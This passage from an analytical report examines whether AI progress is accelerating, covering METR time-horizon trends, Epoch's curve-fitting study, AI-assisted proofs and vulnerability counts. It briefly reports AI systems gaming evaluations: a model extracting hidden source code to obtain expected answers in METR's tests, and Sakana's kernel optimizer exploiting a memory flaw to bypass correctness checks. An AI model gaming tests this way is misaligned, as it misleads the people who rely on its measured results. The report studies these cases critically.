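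Lewis's objection is strongest against claims of gradual acceleration. Stretching the vertical axis in the right way turns any steadily rising curve into a straight line, and a different stretch makes a straight line bend upwards. A sudden change of pace is better evidence than a gradual one, provided the data are precise enough to show it. If the slope doubles on a certain date, it still doubles on that date after any smooth stretching of the axis, because the stretching multiplies the slopes just before and just after by the same amount.

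### Jumps, steeper lines and bends

Three changes can put a new model above the old trend. Suppose an index has been rising by 15 points a year. In a one-off jump, it gains an extra eight points at once and then goes back to 15 a year, so AI stays about six months ahead of the old schedule. With a steeper line, it rises by 30 points every year from then on. With an upward bend, the yearly gain keeps growing, for example from 20 points to 27 and then 36.

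Claim 3, that AI progress as a whole is faster, requires at least the steeper line, and claim 4, that the pace is still rising, requires the bend. For the first few months all three patterns look alike, with one or two models scoring above the old trend. The patterns can also be mixed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) plotted Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay redrew the chart and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fitted it well.

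A steeper line and a bend can have very different consequences. If a time horizon doubles every four months, the fourth doubling arrives at month 16. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the fourth arrives after 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + 2.92 months, or at month 13.8, just under ten weeks earlier.

The steady series reaches its tenth doubling at month 40. In the shrinking series, the *n*th doubling arrives at month 40 × (1 − 0.9^*n*), which is below 40 for every *n*, so infinitely many doublings fit in before month 40. No real technology could do this. Something would have to slow it down first, but we can't tell from the formula what would slow it or when.

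| Months since the start | Steady doublings | Shrinking doublings | Ratio of the two horizons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| 16 | 4 | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| 24 | 6 | 8.7 | 6.5 |
| 36 | 9 | 21.9 | about 7,400 |

After a year the horizons differ by a factor of only 1.3. METR's January 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes, so the upper bound was more than four times the lower. With error bars that wide, a reader could not tell the two series apart on a chart after a year, even though they imply very different futures.

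### How long a change of pace takes to detect

Suppose the index that rises by 15 points a year suddenly starts rising by 30. A new leading model appears every two months, the first on the day of the change, and the scores scatter around the true line with a standard deviation of 3 points. An analyst who knows the exact old slope fits a new line to the releases since the change and checks whether its slope is above 15. An analyst who only checked whether scores were above the old line could mistake a one-off jump for a faster pace.

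The uncertainty of the new slope, its standard error, is the scatter divided by the square root of Σ(*t* − *t̄*)², where *t* is each release date in months and *t̄* is their average. After four months there are three releases, at months 0, 2 and 4, so the sum is 8 and the standard error is about 12.7 points a year. The true change of 15 points a year is only 1.2 times as large, and chance could easily produce a change of that size. After twelve months there are seven releases, so the sum is 112 and the standard error is 3.4 points a year. The change is then 4.4 times the standard error.

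Analysts often treat two standard errors as the threshold for taking a result seriously, and this example passes it between the sixth and eighth months. If the pace had risen by half instead of doubling, the change would amount to only 2.2 standard errors after a full year. A full explosion would be much easier to see, since a twelvefold speed-up on the same index would amount to 13 standard errors after four months. The curve should therefore soon confirm or refute a claim that an explosion is well under way, but it is much less useful for testing a claim that one is just beginning.

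These figures assume that the analyst knows when the change happened. People usually look at the chart first and then pick the date after which the points seem to rise fastest. This raises the number of false alarms, because random scatter nearly always makes some stretch look steep. With a 5% false alarm rate and ten independent candidate dates, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 40%. Real candidate dates share much of the same data, so the chance is lower, but still well above 5%. An analyst can avoid this problem by choosing the date for a reason outside the chart, such as the day a company gave its researchers a new model, or by testing the proposed trend on later data.

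### Epoch's study of acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) used the second remedy. It examined four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index combining several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a test in which models write code for unusual machine learning problems. It fitted eight curves to each measure, *y*, as a function of time, *t*.

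| Curve | Form | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | *y* = *a* + *bt* | The pace never changes |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Reasoning models start at a new level and improve at their own pace |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two that meet at a break | The data determine whether and when the pace changed |
| Log-augmented | *y* = *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | The pace rises, but ever more gently |
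| Quadratic | *y* = *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | The pace rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | *y* = *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* above 1 | The pace rises at a rate that depends on *p* |
| Exponential | *y* = *a* + *b*e^(*ct*) | The pace rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | *y* = *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | The measure becomes infinite on a definite date |

Because Epoch used the logarithm of the time horizon, a straight line for that measure already means exponential growth in hours.

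A flexible curve can nearly always fit past data better than a less flexible one, so closeness of fit alone would have favoured the more dramatic curves. Epoch used cross-validation instead. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured the error in the curve's predictions for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated. The main conclusions stayed the same across four ways of preparing the data, such as using only record-breaking models or all the main numbered releases from three companies.

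Progress had sped up on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Across these three, the reasoning split predicted best. It fits one line to reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, and another to all other models. Reasoning models started above the earlier trend and improved two to three times as fast as other models. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best.

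Epoch suggested that WeirdML V2 might differ because it gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on those conditions. The benchmark also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate are not fully independent. Two of the benchmarks in the mathematics index, FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME, also feed into the ECI, and all three measures lean towards mathematics and programming. Developers can easily train models in those fields by trial and error because a computer can check the answers automatically, so progress in other fields may not have sped up as much.

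Epoch could not identify a single law of growth. It tested how stable each ranking of curves was by repeatedly leaving out one observation or a tenth of the data. A curve remained among the best if it beat the leader in at least 5% of these trials, and on any one measure, several accelerating curves did. Records are few, and over six months a hyperbola can look much like a straight line with a steeper slope. The data therefore fit both a pace that has settled at a higher level and one that keeps rising.

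The study gives good evidence that progress sped up in 2024, but hardly any that AI caused the speedup by doing research. Within the same few months, models began to write out their reasoning, and companies expanded trial-and-error training and let models use more computing power to answer each question. Human researchers could have made all three changes. The early-2026 forum post *METR Time Horizons* attributed the faster trend to the rapid growth of trial-and-error training. It predicted that the doubling time would return to seven months in 2026 or 2027, once such training took up a sizable share of spending on computing and could no longer grow as fast.

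### When the tasks run out

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model sometimes fails, and by 2026 it had few left. In January METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. People had completed only five of those 31 under timed conditions, and METR relied on estimates for the rest.

A month later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, advised against taking the number literally. In May, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. At one doubling every four months, going from 8.5 to 55 hours would take about 11 months. The chart was least precise for the newest models, which matter most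 for deciding whether a speed-up has just begun.

Thin data also make the measure easier to distort. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that the best models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, and that only 14 tasks fell in that range. The topics were public, so a developer could raise its model's score, even unintentionally, by training on similar problems.

Models can distort their measured results by cheating. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same basic set-up. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its estimated horizon depended heavily on whether METR counted such attempts as successes or failures.

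### How much modelling choices matter

The January revision also showed how much the trend depends on the choice of tasks. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, mostly because old models had lower horizons on the new suite and recent models had higher ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. For models released since 2024, the doubling time fell from 109 days to 89. A reader comparing the old and new figures might have mistaken the change in the test for an acceleration in AI. METR replied that most individual estimates stayed within their earlier error bars and that the better suite justified a slight change in what was measured.

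The statistical method affects the time horizons more than their trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and an error as large as the typical difference between people could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

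Nguyen and Fithian reached a similar view using a more flexible model. It predicted success better than the straight-line version and moved some horizons outside METR's 95% intervals, mainly for systems in the flat stretch between two and 30 minutes. But when they plotted each system's underlying ability instead of its horizon, the chart almost matched METR's published one. They concluded that METR may have been measuring ability well but reporting it as a horizon. They also warned that longer tasks might contain another flat or steep stretch, which would look like a change in the pace of AI progress.

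METR has defended its use of an exponential trend by showing that, for models released from 2019 to March 2025, an exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola did. That comparison ended just as the faster trend was becoming visible, and Epoch's later study, which found that accelerating curves predicted better, has largely superseded it.

### Are the tasks realistic?

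Witkin's *Against the METR graph* makes the harshest criticism of the time horizon and concludes that the graph "cannot be saved". The tasks are cleaner than real work. They have answers that a program can mark, rarely penalise a single mistake and involve no other people. METR itself scored the original tasks for "messiness", and no model of the time succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin also estimates that about a third of the main group of tasks had solutions online, so models could have learned them during training.

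Most of his criticism concerns the human times. On average, about three people completed each task in the main group. METR found most of these people through its employees' professional contacts and paid them by the hour, which rewards slowness, although it also offered bonuses for speed. The contractors also lacked the background knowledge that employees have. When METR tried problems from its own code, its engineers finished them 5 to 18 times faster than the contractors. A "five-hour task" may therefore take an hour for someone who knows the project. The published error bars don't include this uncertainty, because they are calculated as if the human times were exact.

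METR accepts much of this. It compares its contractors to new hires or freelancers and warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a professional's daily work. METR's *Notes* also report that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code changes by recent AI agents that passed the automatic tests. METR's main defence is that the trend matters more than the level. If its figures for how long tasks take humans were all ten times too high, every horizon would be ten times too long, but the doubling time would stay the same.

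Witkin answers that the errors are probably not uniform. Experts couldn't do the short tasks much faster, but they might finish the long ones in a fraction of the recorded time. Suppose the recorded times are right for the one-minute tasks, but the ten-hour tasks really take an hour. The range then contains 5.9 doublings instead of 9.2, so a measured doubling time of four months would really be about six months. This is a fair objection to the measured speed of the trend. ErnestScribbler also could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would cause a related bias.

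Such an error could create a false acceleration if it affects only the longest tasks, because it would inflate the recent gains but not the early ones, making a steady pace look like a rising one. An error that grows evenly with each doubling of task length would change the pace of the whole trend by the same proportion, so a steady trend would still look steady. The first possibility deserves to be taken seriously because METR has the fewest human times for the longest tasks.

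METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons on other benchmarks to test whether the trend holds outside software. Horizons doubled every two to six months in science questions, mathematics contests and competitive programming. Horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. Self-driving improved more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. These results support METR's claim that fast growth is not limited to its own tasks, though most of these benchmarks also have answers that are easy to check.

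Evidence from workplaces is less favourable. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, extended METR's chart to newer models using their ECI scores and compared the results with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. For September's best models, the extension gave a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate (this works out to about 12 minutes). Some of the gap may come from requests that nobody could have carried out, as Naam discusses, but it is still far too large to treat benchmark hours as hours of office work. Similarly, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that the two models at the top of the ECI did not meet Epoch's own standard for employees on real tasks.

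### The latest figures

On 20 November 2026 METR published a new version of the chart, with much longer and more open-ended tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its full title adds that they "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027, but this has not happened so far.

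METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgement. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is part of AI research, so a horizon of a week on checkable tasks does not mean AI can do a week of a researcher's job.

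The latest doubling time is no shorter than the 89 days, or 2.9 months, that METR gave in January for models since 2024. The difference is not good evidence of a slowdown, because METR has changed its tasks again, and the last such change moved the figure by 20 days. But the record is evidence against an upward bend that began in 2024. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about nine minutes on METR's original tasks. If the horizon had doubled every four months since then, it would have reached about 27 hours by November 2026. If each doubling had taken 10% less time than the last, it would have reached nearly 1,400 hours, or about eight months of full-time work. The measured horizon of a working week, about 40 hours, is much closer to the steady projection. If doubling times began to shrink only this summer, the two curves would still be almost indistinguishable.

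## When is a striking result evidence of a jump in capability?

Many announcements rest on a few striking results, as Musk's did in July, because a solved problem impresses people more than a point on a chart. Such a result is evidence of a jump only if it is real and earlier systems would have failed given the same effort. Two well-publicised results of 2025 were not real.

### Two announcements that failed

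The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks the many unsolved problems Paul Erdős left behind. In October 2025 another mathematician, Mark Sellke, wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5 had identified ten problems that were "listed as open". According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, then made the stronger claim that the model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

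*Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025) reports that Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" means only that he does not know of a paper that solves the problem, and GPT-5 had found papers he had missed. The solutions were correct but already published, so exposing the error took someone who knew how the list worked, and checking the mathematics would not have been enough. Weil's post disappeared, and The Decoder argued that the important result was GPT-5's usefulness for searching the literature.

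The other failure concerned AI research itself. In February 2025 the Japanese start-up Sakana AI announced an "AI CUDA Engineer", a system that rewrites kernels, the small programs that run a neural network's basic operations on a graphics chip. The company claimed that common operations ran 10 to 100 times faster than in PyTorch, the standard software (Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*). Faster kernels let researchers do more AI research with the same chips, so a real gain of that size would have been a large step towards the feedback loop that Chan and colleagues describe.

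Outside analysts could not verify the speed-ups. Sakana then admitted that its system had found a memory exploit in the test code that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

The system generates many versions of a kernel, keeps the fast ones and builds on them. A search like this finds whatever raises the score, and a loophole in the test can raise it far more than good engineering. Sakana's own researchers later measured this effect in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). Their system achieved an average speed-up of 3.13 times on 200 tasks from a widely used test, but the average fell to 1.49 when they removed the tasks with loopholes. In some tasks, the correct outputs were so small that rounding errors could hide a wrong answer. Some fake kernels appeared to run 50 to 120 times as fast, and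 just four fakes at 80 times would lift an average over 200 tasks from 1.49 to about 3.1.

### Checking a proof that nobody has read

By 2026 AI was solving open math problems. In May OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes it as the first somewhat famous problem resolved this way. Bloom had named it among the ten most important Erdős problems in April, so that ranking was not a reaction to the announcement. Liam Price, working with GPT-5.4 Pro, settled another problem on Bloom's site.

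On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about where a certain function equals zero, and it limits how unevenly the prime numbers can be spread. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge published no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for formal proofs. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a computer usually checks every step of a formal proof down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

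Sakana had also relied on an automatic check, so one might worry that Claude had found a flaw in Lean. Eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on the blog Xena, with four questions to ask about such proofs. Does the formal statement match the theorem as mathematicians understand it? Does the code compile? Does it prove that statement? Does it rely on a bug in Lean? Errors in the formal statement can be subtle. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

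The day after Alpöge's release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four questions in the proof's favour. The statement came from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had already vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same output. Two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was the one in Mathlib, and several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of those checkers have been formally proved to be incapable of accepting a false proof.

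These precautions were reasonable. Breitner, who wrote one of the two verified checkers, reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people found some in Lean's core program and in other checkers. However, he had not seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug without being asked.

Lean code is weaker evidence when it accompanies a written paper, because the two may not match. On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results at once. Buzzard counted 722 papers. Lean code accompanied 290 theorems, but in about 38 cases it did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. One paper proved a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its code covered only a corollary. Three papers without Lean code contained a sign error. Torres also cites Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that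 the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, did not correspond to the written proof.

AI has also made checking faster. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. One mathematician had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil wrote that several people had used AI models to find problems in the proof.

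### Attempts, guidance and money

A proof that passes such checks is correct no matter how many failed attempts came before it, but the number of attempts affects what we can infer from it about the model. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving each hard problem it tries. If its developer runs it on 20 problems, the chance of at least one success is 18%. With 500 problems, the chance is over 99%. A company with 25 times the budget will therefore almost certainly have a success to announce, even though its model is no better.

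Companies rarely publish their failures, but at least one failed attempt at the Riemann hypothesis is known. By August an Anthropic employee who was not a mathematician had told Claude to "take a real stab" at it and had left the mathematics to the model, but this did not produce a proof. Alpöge then succeeded after months of repeated work with Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises his account, in which he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is therefore much stronger evidence of what an expert and a model can do together than of what the model could have done alone.

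The Riemann Hypothesis places all the interesting zeros on a single line, and mathematicians had long known that they lie within 1/2 of it. Aaronson (2026) mentions in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that AI had already taken an intermediate step before Alpöge's announcement, reducing this distance to 3/8.

The October release is better evidence of what a model can do with little guidance. Torres cites a report in *Quanta Magazine* that most of the release's results came from a single prompt. But METR points out that a generic prompt can hide the expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model and verifying the answer.

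A cheap success on every problem tried can be more informative about a jump in capability than an expensive success on a famous problem. Williams' newsletter reported that OpenAI spent millions on the Navier–Stokes problem. By contrast, in January 2026 Yuksekgonul and colleagues improved on the best known results for five optimization problems at trivial cost. They had attempted only those five, so we know their success rate.

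The best evidence against luck is repetition. On 23 November Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the famous P ≠ NP conjecture, and OpenAI released its own about four hours later. The theorem concerns the permanent, a quantity computed from a square table of numbers. No method that uses only addition and multiplication can compute it efficiently, although efficient methods exist for a close relative, the determinant. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, compares the two results. For an *n* × *n* table, the required number of operations grows at least like

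e^(*c* (log *n*)^(4/3))

in Anthropic's proof, for some constant *c*, while OpenAI's has 5/4 in place of 4/3. A polynomial such as *n*⁵ equals e^(5 log *n*), so both bounds eventually exceed every polynomial, but Anthropic's grows faster. According to 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, the proofs share some ideas but differ at several key steps.

Two companies are unlikely to have both got lucky on the same problem on the same day. But the coincidence also suggests that leading models could already solve it, so the ability may have appeared earlier than 23 November.

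Hundreds of new results in one day can also come from steady improvement, without a sudden change in the model. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and fails if any of them is wrong. A model that gets 4% of steps wrong succeeds 2% of the time. If the error rate halves to 2%, the model succeeds 13% of the time. Two more halvings raise this to 37% and then 61%. Each halving is the same amount of progress, but together they take the model from almost never succeeding to usually succeeding, and it starts solving many other problems of similar length at about the same time. Real models can go back and fix their mistakes, so these numbers are only an illustration.

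### A jump in exploiting software flaws

Claude Mythos Preview shows how much a comparison with earlier models helps. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to the model because of its hacking ability, giving it only to selected organizations so that they could secure their software. Anthropic wrote that engineers with no security training had asked the model to find serious flaws overnight and had woken up to a complete, working attack. This anecdote is impressive and shows how little guidance the model needed, but we can't tell from it how an earlier model would have done.

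In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and treated finding a flaw in a program as a separate skill from exploiting it, which means building an attack that works. Epoch judged that Mythos Preview was a real jump in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical gain in finding them was unclear.

One model seven months ahead of the trend could reflect a one-off jump or the start of a faster pace. A rise in the number of flaws found would not show whether models have become better at finding them, because people may be searching more. In April, for example, Anthropic promised up to $100 million worth of Mythos Preview use for finding and fixing flaws.

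### Counting discoveries instead of choosing them

Anecdotes are a biased sample because people retell the striking ones. In August 2026 Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR tried to avoid this by collecting public records of discoveries in security, mathematics and algorithms. They looked for changes in slope around January 2026, when AI's effects could plausibly have become visible. They counted discoveries whether or not anyone credited AI, so their data also include cases where AI only helped a person.

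The sharpest acceleration was in software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could use.

| Software | Disclosed in 2025 | Disclosed in 2026 | Credited or linked to AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 18 confirmed, 9 more possible |
| cURL (data transfer) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 15 |
| Firefox (web browser) | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 26 |

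At its 2025 rate, OpenSSL would have had three or four disclosures by early August, so chance cannot explain the 39 it had. The increase includes nontrivial flaws. In cURL, the number rated above "low" severity rose from two to 14, although 12 of the 15 AI-linked flaws were rated low. At Microsoft, only about 1% of disclosures show any sign of AI. People there may be using AI without saying so, or searching harder for other reasons.

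In one database, the number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used grew by 10% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while disclosures grew by 45%. Attacks often come months or years after a disclosure, so this gap may narrow.

METR found some acceleration in mathematics but considered the evidence weak. It checked lists of open problems that mathematicians had drawn up beforehand, so that nobody could decide afterwards that a solved problem was important. Ben Green's list of 100 problems had 13 dated solutions from 2019 to 2025, just under two a year. Three more problems were fully or partly solved between then and mid-August 2026, two of them with AI. At the old rate, the chance of three or more in that time would have been about 11%, so the result is only suggestive. Solutions to Erdős problems also seemed to speed up, but METR had to infer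 many of their dates, and there had already been an unexplained increase in 2024.

In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) used about 20 years of records from a large preprint server and found little acceleration outside AI itself. Papers did not contain more theorems than before. An AI review of 4,800 proofs found, if anything, more errors in 2025 than in earlier years, which is odd if mathematicians were using AI to check their work. But most of Brand's data end in 2025, so they do not contradict an acceleration in 2026. Monthly submissions in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July, though METR sensibly declined to treat submissions as discoveries.

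### Why algorithms looked different

METR found no clear acceleration in seven measures of algorithmic progress. These bear most directly on the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion.

The most relevant example is the nanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. Training times fell about 700-fold from 2019 to 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. Five contributions came from AI, but they account for a fairly small share of the gain. Progress nearly stopped between January and August 2025 and has been regular since. Some of the later gains may come from uncredited AI contributions, but we can't tell from the data.

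In a competition to train an image classifier as fast as possible, an AI system cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, an ordinary improvement for that competition. Stockfish, a leading chess program, has kept gaining about 50 rating points a year, and no language model has received credit for any of those gains. A contest to compress a fixed portion of Wikipedia has had no new record since October 2023.

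METR offered four possible explanations for the difference between fields. First, people may have spent far more on using AI to find vulnerabilities than on using it to find better algorithms. Second, some problems may suit language models better than others, because of how companies train the models or because of the problems themselves. Third, companies may keep algorithmic discoveries secret. Finally, noisy or incomplete data may hide a real acceleration.

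Money alone does not seem to explain the nanoGPT result. The AI researcher Jerry Tworek noted how much entrants had already used AI in the competition and concluded that "we have at least a few nights of good sleep ahead". The two projects also had different starting points. OpenSSL had so few disclosures in 2025 that a modest search effort could multiply them, whereas nanoGPT was already improving so quickly that AI would have to contribute a lot to visibly bend the trend. The lack of a clear bend in August is therefore some evidence against a large acceleration of AI research, but it is weaker evidence than it looks.

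### What happened after the count

METR published its count on 14 August, before most of the year's famous results. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September. Its October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximately optimal solutions to many problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards that proof for years, complained that the paper was impossible to read "without AI help" (quoted in Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). Early in November, AI proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which rules out a class of quantum speed-ups. Aaronson, who posed it with Ambainis, writes that they had wanted an answer since 2009 (*Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, 2026). The Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP followed within weeks.

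These results greatly strengthen the case for an acceleration in mathematics. METR had considered the Millennium Prize problems too sparse to analyse, because people had solved only one of the seven since 2000. At that rate, the chance of two or more being solved in the 14 weeks after METR's count would have been about one in 20,000. Even if the true rate were five times higher, the chance would have been less than one in 700. The Clay Mathematics Institute fixed the list in 2000, so nobody could have chosen the problems to make AI look good.

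One of METR's seven flat series, the matrix-multiplication exponent, has also moved sharply. The exponent measures how fast the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers grows with their size. From 2010 to 2024, mathematicians lowered the best known value by only 0.0024, to about 2.3713. OpenAI's October release lowered it to 2.25, an improvement about 50 times as large. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that OpenAI proved on 24 November that 2.25 is the exact value. The series therefore can't improve any further, and a flat line from now on will not mean that AI has slowed down.

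A matrix multiplication method with a better exponent does not necessarily make AI faster, even though neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices (tables of numbers). The exponent describes only how the work grows for very large matrices, so the method can be slower at the sizes people use. The nanoGPT and image competitions are closer to everyday AI research.

It is unclear how far success in mathematics carries over to AI research. Williams suggests that proving the Riemann hypothesis may resemble the mathematical optimization that improves AI models, but that the ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects much faster AI progress, partly because of mathematics. One reason for doubt is that a computer can check a proof with little computation and near certainty, whereas testing a new training method may take an expensive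 experiment with a noisy result.

### The best result and the usual one

A model that fails 99 times and then finds a proof has succeeded, because the proof checker Lean automatically rejects the failed attempts. In most other work, somebody has to find and correct each failure, so the model's usefulness depends on how well it usually performs.

The fixes that METR showed to maintainers came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark based on real software bugs. If maintainers also rejected half of the passing fixes from a model that scored 80%, only about 40% of its fixes would be acceptable. METR added that human feedback or better instructions could improve the result, so it is not an upper limit on what the models can do.

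Typical performance is improving quickly too. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, and that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

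Most of the year's progress on this test came before Fable 5.2, although its lead over those two models looks like a jump because its score is nearly double theirs. On the S-shaped curve that Epoch uses for benchmarks, going from 2.5% to 21% takes more than twice as much improvement as going from 21% to 41.3%. The best agent still falls short of a professional on more than half of the projects.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tests models on questions that people find easy, at the opposite end of the difficulty range from the Riemann hypothesis. The Google researchers wrote its 544 questions by starting from ones that at least one model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but the average fell to 86% when the researchers required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and slightly altered questions. Visual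 perception accounted for 73% of the errors, so they were not spread evenly, even though random slips at a rate of 3% would cause a drop of that size over about five tries. Extra reasoning helped far less on visual questions than on text, so longer thinking alone will probably not close much of the gap.

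## Can researchers tell how much faster AI makes them?

Counting discoveries works in mathematics and security because people publish them. Most AI research happens inside companies, so the evidence for claim 2, that AI makes researchers more productive, comes largely from the researchers themselves. They try to estimate uplift, which is how many times as much work a person gets done with AI as without it. They can't observe how much they would have done without AI, but an experiment can estimate this by taking AI away at random.

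### The trial of early 2025

METR ran the best-known experiment of this kind between February and June 2025 and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for five years on average. Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long every task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

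Because the developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, they could not make AI look useful by writing longer code or splitting one job into three. Earlier field studies counted lines of code or batches of changes and found gains of 14% to 51%, but some of those gains may have come from padding.

Across 246 tasks, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Beforehand, they had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had done so by 20%. They thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.80), but they had actually worked 0.84 times as fast (1 ÷ 1.19). Outside experts' forecasts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction in time and machine learning specialists 38%.

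The slowdown result is now dated. Becker and colleagues warned that it might not hold for later models or other kinds of work, and only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. The developers' misjudgement is still relevant because many of the uplift figures people now cite are also self-estimates.

### Developers who would not give up AI

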